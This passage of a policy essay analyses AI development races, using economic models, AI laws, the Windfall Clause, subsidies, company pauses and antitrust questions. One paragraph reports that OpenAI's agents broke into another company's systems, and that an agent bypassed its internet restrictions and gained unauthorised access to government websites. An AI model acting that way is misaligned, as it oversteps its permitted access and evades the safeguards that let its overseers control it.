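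Gan's model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up, because it leaves out income from customers. A company that uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety and 75 percent for research has none left for customers, so one that needed their income could not speed up as much.

The advantage of limiting speed also depends on how long the regulator can delay development. The very low risks in the last column require development to take years longer. With the original safety share and a delay of at most a year, the common rule left a risk of 47 percent, only slightly lower than the risk under a 25 percent safety share with no speed limit. A regulator that can delay development only briefly may therefore gain almost as much from requiring safety work, and could do both.

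Safety checks can slow a race a little if they take time and every company must complete them before release. If each company has to wait an extra month, none loses its place. But the companies can still rush the rest of the work, and a fixed waiting period does not limit how fast they develop the next system.

### What current AI laws act on

None of the three main laws that apply or will soon apply to developers of advanced AI limits how fast they may improve their systems.

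| Law | Date | Main requirement | Limits the speed of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for the most powerful models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits of developers | No |

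The EU's rules come closest to a minimum standard. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also places duties on companies that use AI in sensitive fields, so it covers both the developers and the users of AI in Laufer and colleagues' model. Their model favours setting standards for both groups only if those standards require more safety than companies would provide anyway, which the Act's standards may or may not do.

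A fine reduces a developer's income but still lets it win the prize. In the short-race model, losing the income from a few steps hardly affected behaviour, and a developer that expects to dominate a huge market may accept even a large fine. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw an AI model could have more effect because it can take away a developer's lead, but this power applies to particular models and does not limit the pace of research.

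New York's law mainly requires developers to disclose information. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which could produce some of the near-miss records that researchers lack. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are tiny compared with the income of the largest AI companies. Publishing safety plans may reveal a company's carelessness to its customers and the courts, but companies still gain an advantage by developing the technology first.

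The effect of Illinois's audits will depend on what an auditor loses by missing a fault. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient unless someone else checks the work. Bova and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. An audit also covers only what the law requires it to check. Like the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, a law that requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed does not, in Gan's model, remove the incentive to hurry.

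### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

The usual objection to all these rules is that compliance has fixed costs. If an audit and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. Some small companies will close or never start. Large ones may then support regulation because it keeps competitors out.

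Many laws exempt small developers. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and New York's law covers only large developers. An exemption works well when danger grows with size, but badly when a small organisation can cause a disaster, as a small laboratory can with a dangerous virus. Companies may also stay just below the threshold, and a threshold based on computing power will miss dangerous systems if developers learn to build them with less.

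Another answer is to place more of the duty on the general developer, which can do the work once for everyone who uses its system. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that putting every requirement on specialists could burden "the 'little guy'". In their example, a weak standard on the specialist alone nearly eliminated its profit, while standards on both companies raised it. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that bind only the specialist than against rules that also bind the general developer.

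Safety research has large fixed costs, even without regulation. Trout notes that more competition can reduce such research, because each company spreads the cost over fewer sales. Companies can lower their costs by sharing the results. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes. A regulator could also publish test methods for every developer to use, so that small companies would not have to invent their own.

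The form of a rule also affects which companies bear its burden. Paperwork costs a harmless company as much as a dangerous one, whereas a penalty falls only on companies caught behaving unsafely. Insurance premiums can depend on how much danger a company creates, so a small company with a safe product should pay little. A small company with a very dangerous product might be unable to afford cover. The rule is meant to keep such a company out of the market, because the company could not pay for the damage its product might cause.

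Fewer racers may also make a race less dangerous, as most of the models discussed earlier predict, but that is a poor reason to make compliance needlessly expensive. Costly paperwork drives out the companies with the least money, which are not necessarily the ones taking the greatest risks, and leaves the largest racers competing for the same prize.

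## Can the reward for coming first be made smaller?

Developers rush because the winner gets more than the loser. A regulator who narrows that gap can weaken the motive to cut corners without judging how safe anyone's work is. In the two-firm game described earlier, the winner took the whole prize of 100, and unsafe development had the higher expected reward whatever the rival did. Suppose a rule now gives 55 to the winner and 45 to the loser. An unsafe firm with a safe rival still wins 80 percent of the time, but its average reward is only 53, and the 10 percent risk of disaster lowers that to 47.7, which is less than the 50 it would average by being safe.

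| A firm's expected winnings with a 55–45 split | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 42.3 |
| Firm is unsafe | 47.7 | 40.5 |

Safe development is now better in both columns. But with a 55–45 split, a firm still gains by cutting corners if each unsafe firm adds less than about 6 percent risk of disaster. That threshold was 37.5 percent when the winner took everything. To deter firms from adding a 1 percent risk, the regulator would have to limit the winner's share to about 50.8 percent.

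A tax that took half of both rewards would not change what the firms do in this game, because it would halve every figure in the table. Such a tax could work if the firms had something else to lose. In Gan's model, each company has a business that it keeps unless there is a catastrophe, and the prize is worth three times as much as that business. If the prize were worth only as much as the business, racing companies would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

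Narrowing the gap also weakens the reason to do research at all. In the patent example, two firms each spent 25 to win 100. If the 100 is split 55–45, only 10 depends on winning, so each would spend 2.5. If research speeds up in proportion to spending, the invention would take ten times as long. A firm could also collect 45 for doing nothing, so the rule would have to pay the runner-up only after it finishes the work.

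For AI, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages but warn that policymakers have few ways to do it. They describe three sources of advantage: customers' use of a product supplies data that improves it, a company's best models help it build the next ones, and customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. A regulator could make leaving easier by requiring companies to let customers take their data and settings elsewhere. It can do little about companies using their best models to build the next ones, because a company can use a model internally before selling it to anyone. Choi and colleagues therefore think direct rules based on risk may still be necessary.

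### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, companies would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a speed limit if each immediately published all its capability findings. Publication removes the contest because nobody can get ahead. It also reduces how much a company gains by adding danger. Suppose one of three companies does extra research that would bring its own system forward by three months if it kept the findings secret. If it publishes them, the whole industry finishes one month sooner. The research adds the same hazard either way, but with publication the company saves only a third as much time.

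If companies kept separate systems and only the contest disappeared, each would still ignore the danger to its rivals and work faster than under the common rule.

Gan names three ways real publication falls short. First, companies may publish late, which brings back part of the contest. With the head-start advantage he assumes, a company that published three months late would improve its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Second, companies may keep some research private, and they would most like to hide their best findings. Inspectors would have to look for undisclosed research, which may be as hard as judging safety. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Restricting sharing to domestic companies would avoid this only if nothing leaked.

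The model also assumes that research uses only computing power for which a company has no better use. In reality, a company that must give away its findings would prefer to let others pay for the research. The resulting drop in research might be welcome if the technology is very dangerous, but it would be a serious loss if the technology is a vaccine.

An even greater problem is that publication can spread the danger. Gan counts the hazard from a fixed group of companies, but anyone with the right equipment can use a published method. In 2011, two teams of scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then accepted revised papers the following year. Once the papers were published, the board could not have made the methods secret again. Open publication therefore suits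 technologies whose danger comes from rushed development, but is a poor choice for those that a malicious person could use as a weapon.

Publishing only safety findings would avoid most of this danger, but it would leave the contest in place.

### Sharing the winnings

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity. The amount would depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

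| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits.

Signing costs little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value for a company that, as of 2019, had a 1 percent chance of earning them, though their stated discount rate of 10 percent a year gives nearly $1 billion. They argue that American law would allow the promise because courts judge a corporate decision by what managers could expect when they made it. For the same reason, Facebook could lawfully give Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later brought him more than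 $5 billion.

The clause was meant to spread wealth. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it would also make a race safer, using Armstrong and colleagues' model. When capabilities are public in that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. A loser who values the winner's donations minds losing less, so the clause lowers enmity:

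new enmity = enmity × (1 − pledge) ÷ (1 − pledge × (1 − v)),

where v is what a donated dollar is worth to the companies. The table applies this to a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, when a donated dollar is worth 80 cents.

| Share of winnings pledged | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 56% | 0.43 |
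| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 66% | 1 | 0% | 0.87 |

A leader that gives up two thirds of its winnings more than doubles its expected payoff, because it no longer faces a 60 percent risk of losing everything. But a pledge of 10 percent, roughly what the brackets in O'Keefe and colleagues' example require, hardly changes the risk. A clause designed to make a race safer would have to require a far larger pledge than one designed to share wealth.

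Bova and colleagues find that companies accept large pledges more readily when the race is more dangerous. In their standard example, with two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both would pledge everything if they valued a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five companies, their formula lowers that threshold to about 33 cents. However, a company's capability in the model stays the same no matter how little it keeps, while a real company that had pledged all its profits would struggle to find investors.

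Every company also benefits from its rivals' pledges, whether or not it signs. Bova and colleagues solve this by having the clause take effect only when all competitors have joined, so a single holdout can block it.

A company that learns it is ahead may want to leave. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies have no incentive to leave during the race, but their formulas support this claim less strongly. In the standard example, with everything pledged and a donated dollar worth 60 cents, the leader gets 0.6 by staying. If it is 0.4 ahead, it can get 0.8 by leaving, although this creates a 20 percent risk of disaster. It gains by leaving whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens in about 72 percent of races. In most of those, its lead is large enough that it would be completely safe even after leaving, but in about 16 percent of all races, leaving would bring back some danger.

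Renegotiation could help. In this example, a pledge of 30 percent would remove the risk and give the leader 0.88, so the leader would prefer that pledge to leaving.

After the race, the winner has the strongest reason to break its promise. In a 2020 critique reproduced in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. His figure assumes a very harsh clause. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, with world output at its 2060 level in their example, such a company would owe about $1.7 trillion. Avoiding that payment would still justify spending heavily on lawyers, and the harsher clause that safety requires would make escape more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting can close some loopholes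 but cannot stop a company that intends to break the law. Naming one recipient in advance would at least give that recipient a strong reason to sue.

A tax would not need the companies' consent, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might be better overall. They favour the clause partly because companies could adopt it sooner and it could distribute money across borders. The effect of a tax on safety depends on what else the companies value. In Bova and colleagues' model, a tax has no effect if the companies do not care how the government spends the money, because it cuts the winner's and loser's payoffs by the same proportion. In Gan's model, a tax on the prize alone would slow the race because the companies would still have their businesses to protect.

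Neither the clause nor a tax can redistribute everything a winner gains. A company cannot donate half its influence over a government, although Bova and colleagues assume that a prize such as economic power can be divided like money. If companies race mainly for power or fame, they may hurry just as much even if they give away their profits.

### Credit for coming second

Scientific journals can reward a runner-up without taking much from the winner. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers from scientists who had been scooped within the previous six months. The EMBO journals do not treat a competitor's similar findings as grounds for rejecting a paper if those findings were published while the paper was under review.

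These policies avoid paying firms for doing nothing, because the second team must finish its study. The public also benefits because an independent second result helps show whether the first was correct.

There seems to be no direct evidence that the policies make scientists work more slowly or carefully. They could make being scooped less harmful in structural biology, where scooped teams lost citations mainly because they published in less prominent journals. But a six-month window would often be too short for teams scooped before they had finished their work, and the policies cannot reassure scientists who have not heard of them.

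This approach is harder to use in business, where a second patent on the same invention would destroy much of the value of the first. Some countries' patent laws do give a company a limited right to keep using an invention that it was already using when another firm applied for a patent. The company then loses less by coming second, although it gets no share of the patent.

### Fewer racers with more resources

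A government can also change who races. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, rules on resources and a cautious public project can each improve the outcome under some conditions. In their model, extra resources improve safety only when there are few firms. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, therefore suggests that a government first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress, according to UChicago Harris. Supporting firms before limiting their number could make a crowded race worse.

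The public project would put safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that it could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private companies to be more careful. One plausible reason is that companies would lose less if such a project beat them than if a reckless rival did, especially if the government shared the results. But the project would have to be good enough to win. Companies would have little reason to respond to a project that was years behind, and a government that wanted its project to catch up might start racing too.

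### Cheaper computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a different way to change a race, through the price of computing power. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

When the price falls, developers buy more for both safety and performance. Suppose that spending four times as much on safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, and spending four times as much on performance doubles performance. If a system that is twice as powerful is also twice as hard to make safe, the two effects cancel. If it is four times as hard, the odds of avoiding disaster halve, so a higher price would make the race safer. If it is less than twice as hard, a lower price would make the race safer.

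Nobody knows which case applies to advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that as language models grew larger, they became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates. But teaching a chatbot to give harmless answers may be much easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers.

Subsidising only one developer can help or harm, depending on which one receives the money. In the main example, the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price for one of them.

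| | Power makes safety only a little harder | Power makes safety much harder |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer can cause a disaster | Helping the laggard is better | Helping the leader is better |
| Only the winner can cause a disaster | Helping the leader is better | Helping the leader is better |

When power makes safety much harder, a close race pushes both developers to neglect safety. Helping the leader widens its lead, which lets it do more for safety. When power makes safety only a little harder, both developers are willing to work on safety, and a wider gap pushes the laggard to neglect it. That neglect does more harm if the laggard can cause a disaster without winning. The table compares helping one developer with helping the other, but sometimes it is best to help neither, as in the main example when power makes safety extremely hard.

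A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. But smaller subsidies can raise the risk, so a government that runs short of money partway through could do harm. The result assumes that the developer cares about performance only as a means of winning. If it also wants a more powerful system for its own sake, it may keep rushing after its rivals have given up.

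Helping the more careful developer can also backfire. If one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidizing the more fearful one can push its rival to cut corners to keep up. Subsidizing the less fearful one removes that pressure, and the more fearful one still gives up less safety to compete than its rival would. Jensen and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the less fearful developer was better for this reason. If the developers instead disagree about how difficult safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the one who thinks safety is difficult is better, provided the other considers it trivial. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving many numerical examples, but have not proved them for every case.

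### The danger of a single winner

Reducing the number of racers can increase what the winner controls. A company that beats its only rival may then face no competition and can charge customers more, so mergers may widen the gap in rewards that makes racing attractive. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* examines the extreme case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The effects of centralisation it lists include fewer competing projects, but also less access to advanced AI for the rest of the world and closer ties between the project and the US government. With one project, nobody else at the frontier could expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative.

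A government that sponsors the only developer also has less reason to regulate it strictly, since a safety failure would discredit the government's own project. And a merger is hard to undo once companies have combined their staff, computers and secrets.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a failure by any developer could be catastrophic and the remaining developer would use its lead to work more slowly. For a less dangerous technology, society may lose more from having fewer independent research teams than it gains in safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give developers cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would give the government some control over the developer it had strengthened, but enforcing it would require measuring safety.

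## Can rivals slow down without being forced to?

Two firms might slow down without a regulator if each feared a disaster enough and expected the other to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this can happen. In their model, described earlier, both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above a rising safety threshold. They can race at full speed or pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

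Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm develops, and the hazard is the same however far above it the firms go. Suppose also that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if both race and 5 percent if both only keep pace with the threshold. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both firms find the extra growth worth the danger, and they race.

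If the hazard is above 5 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm whose rival will race regardless may still prefer to race. A leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up half of the 20 percent that its own work would have added, and avoids the danger only until its rival catches up. Slowing down while the rival races is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10 percent.

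| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle range, a leader whose rival never slowed down earned about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing. Even this small loss would keep a profit-seeking firm racing unless it expected its rival to slow down too.

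Firms that are already far above the threshold may keep racing even where pacing is an equilibrium. With a hazard of 6 percent and profits discounted at 15 percent a year, two equally advanced firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 11 months. During a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and still be in danger throughout. At a hazard of 8 percent, they would wait up to 2.3 years. A pause that both firms would have accepted early can therefore become unacceptable to both later.

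In the model, firms consider only the danger to their own profits. At a yearly risk of 3 percent, both firms would race even if the disaster also killed millions of people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account.

### Faster safety research and secret progress

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If the threshold rose 80 percent as fast as a racing firm grows, the two limits in the table would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

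But it doesn't necessarily end racing. Suppose the danger starts at zero and increases steadily as the firms move above the threshold. In the same example, racing remains an equilibrium if each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold adds less than about 4.3 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As the threshold's speed approaches full speed, this limit falls only to about 1 point, because a racing firm then moves above the threshold so slowly that it faces little danger for years.

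Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can hold the firms back. Each firm paces as long as its rival seems to be pacing, and races forever once it sees that the rival has sped up. But if companies keep new models secret for two years, a cheating firm can gain a year's worth of full-speed development before its rival responds.

With a hazard of 6 percent, pacing lasts only if rivals see a new model within about 2.1 years. At 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. Above 10 percent, the delay in seeing a new model doesn't matter, because neither firm wants to speed up even in secret. These periods depend heavily on the example. If profits, discounting and hazard all changed four times as fast, the 2.1-year limit would fall to about six months.

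Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. That would help only if rivals learned enough from the evaluators to notice that a company had sped up.

### Promises with a penalty

Companies could also promise to work safely and punish those that break their promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021; published in *Technology in Society*, 2022) adds such promises to the short race described earlier. Before racing, two developers can pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that refuses may work unsafely without penalty, but one that breaks its pledge may be slowed down as punishment.

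The table shows payoffs per step when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, leaving out small amounts. If either developer refuses, both work unsafely.

| Setback risk | Both keep their pledge | Either refuses | One breaks its pledge and escapes punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 each | 60 each | 120 for the cheat, 0 for its rival |
| 0.6 | 50 each | 30 each | 60 for the cheat, 0 for its rival |

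At a risk of 0.2, developers do better by refusing to pledge than by pledging, so they take the useful risks that a penalty on all unsafe work would discourage. At 0.6, two developers that keep their pledge do better than two that refuse. A developer that refuses gains no advantage over one that is willing to pledge, because the willing one is bound only if the other also pledges. At very high risks, most developers work safely without any pledge.

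Without punishment, breaking the pledge gives a developer a higher payoff than keeping it, 60 against 50. If a developer can reduce a cheat's speed by 1 by giving up 0.3 of its own, the cheat falls behind and wins nothing. If the punisher must give up 1 as well, the cheat still wins, but its payoff falls to about 20. Han and colleagues find that cheats survive when punishment is this inefficient. Some developers also keep their own pledges but leave the punishing to others. A public institution that punishes broken pledges avoids that problem, and simulations with such an institution give similar results.

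The model has only two developers in each race, which may make conditional promises look more reliable than they would be in a larger industry. A company with four rivals cannot develop the same system safely against three of them and unsafely against the fourth, so if one company refuses to promise safe development, all five could be free to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for larger groups, but they leave group pledges to future work.

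### One company slowing alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of three AI companies slows down while its rivals remain free to choose. In the baseline, all three spend half their computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
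| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even in the last row, restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the company lowering its own third of the hazard. If its rivals had kept their original speed, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

The restrained company finishes after 69 months, while its rivals need about 20. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. Even if all three companies promised to adopt the low share, the promise would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

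When one company slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, but speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a small delay by one company would not change its rivals' speed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy one company's responsible practices because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

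Gan's model leaves out this kind of pressure, which may work well for practices that take little time, such as publishing risk reports. But a recruit's approval is a small reward for giving up months of development.

### What AI companies promised and did

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep a promise to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy on developing dangerous models and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition protects Anthropic from falling behind, but it removes the pledge in close races, which are the most dangerous races in several of the models discussed earlier.

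In July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that each company is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a later one lists 1,386. The signatories neither promised to slow their own work nor asked for an immediate pause.

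In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It restarted its largest planned training run of that kind on 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models.

The September pause followed further security failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that one agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and that OpenAI's systems had gained unauthorised access to government websites. It adds that it was unclear whether the pause had ended. A company that has lost control of its own systems has a strong reason to pause whatever its rivals do, so these pauses are weak evidence that companies will slow down before something goes wrong.

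Amodei had published his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, earlier in September. He called for evaluators inside companies, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman* that Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

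Anthropic promised to give evaluators full employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. This is a real case of one company matching another's safety practice, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports that practice. But according to the blog thezvi, neither company has fully kept its promise, partly to protect its trade secrets.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audit results and does not address speed. In Gan's model, companies still have an incentive to hurry under the accord.

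### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay outlines a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and a broader power to control the pace of development. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely.

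The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. This would limit how quickly one generation can speed up the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would need a clear definition of "much more capable", or a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

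Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which would allow about 26 generations a year on the same assumption. Safety and security work is exempt, but the critical blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

Under the broader power, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This power comes closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing than the waiting period does, because the permitted speed of development would depend on the level of safety.

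Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though its smaller research projects continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company is moving more than 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and is holding back the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better.

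In Gan's baseline, if one of the three companies finished the race six weeks late, its chance of the prize would fall from 33 to about 31 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent. The comparison is rough, because delaying one training run by six weeks might not delay the company's later systems by the same amount. Still, it suggests that a short delay by one company matters more for the example it sets for rivals than for directly reducing the risk.

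A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. A company can therefore delay one stage of development while its development speeds up overall.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety improves. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

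OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

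This leaves out the punishment that Han and colleagues found necessary. Checking matters too because, as OpenAI argues, a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same. Amodei's proposal relies on the government for both checks and penalties, but Congress would have to pass a law first.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 1 December) that even Amodei's plan is too weak. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement between governments.

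| Step | Status on 1 December 2026 | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | Withdrawn in its original form in February | Not in a close race |
| OpenAI's August pause | Completed | For two weeks, in one kind of training |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unclear whether it has ended | While it lasts |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | Under way until at least January | Delays one training run |
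| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Internal trial | Slightly |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposal | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Only if companies agree and comply |

None of these steps gives any company a legal duty to slow down, and neither do the AI laws discussed earlier.

### Did any pause slow a rival?

The clearest evidence comes from an earlier delay and suggests that rivals kept going. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If the lead shrank, rivals must have kept advancing during the delay. His statement does not show whether they advanced more slowly than they would have otherwise, and he had an interest in presenting the delay as a large sacrifice.

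OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic's training delay but did not necessarily cause it. Anthropic attributes the delay to its own need for better security and alignment. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI's two-week pause in August slowed anyone else.

Google seems to have kept releasing models during the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if the count is right, it shows little about Google's response, because Google could have slowed its newest research in September and still released models it had already trained.

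Anthropic's latest delay is too recent to judge. OpenAI published its essay within hours after Amodei's, but it did not announce a new pause and must have been working on its proposal before it could read his.

To measure a rival's response, an outsider would need to know what the rival had planned before the pause and how its use of computing power changed afterward. Companies rarely publish either. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders could not see even Anthropic's original November date. According to the blog, Anthropic probably did delay something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators inside several companies could make the comparison if the companies let them see the plans and report them.

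Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day because the stock was joining a major index. The price change therefore doesn't show how costly the delay was.

### Do the proposals protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that would keep others out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly argued in Freedom Bunker that if only large companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies will be able to write them and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei says little about how to control the officials who would hold power over AI.

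OpenAI answers that it wants "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with common standards that allow different technical approaches and keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Amodei says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they complied with safety rules. A company that wanted regulation only as a shield would probably oppose stricter state laws and ask for that protection from lawsuits.

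A racing company can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals, and its proposal isn't wrong just because it is self-interested. But the company may prefer a version of the rule that harms newcomers.

The parts of a proposal can affect competition in different ways. A waiting period for much more capable models would bind the leader first and give others time to catch up. Compulsory audits burden small firms more than large ones. Capability limits would protect the leaders if the leaders chose tests that suited their own methods, or if existing systems could stay in use while newcomers needed permission to build equally capable ones. A regulator could reduce this danger by setting the tests independently and applying the same requirements to existing systems.

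### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

A company can normally slow its own research without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with rivals to do so is much riskier. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

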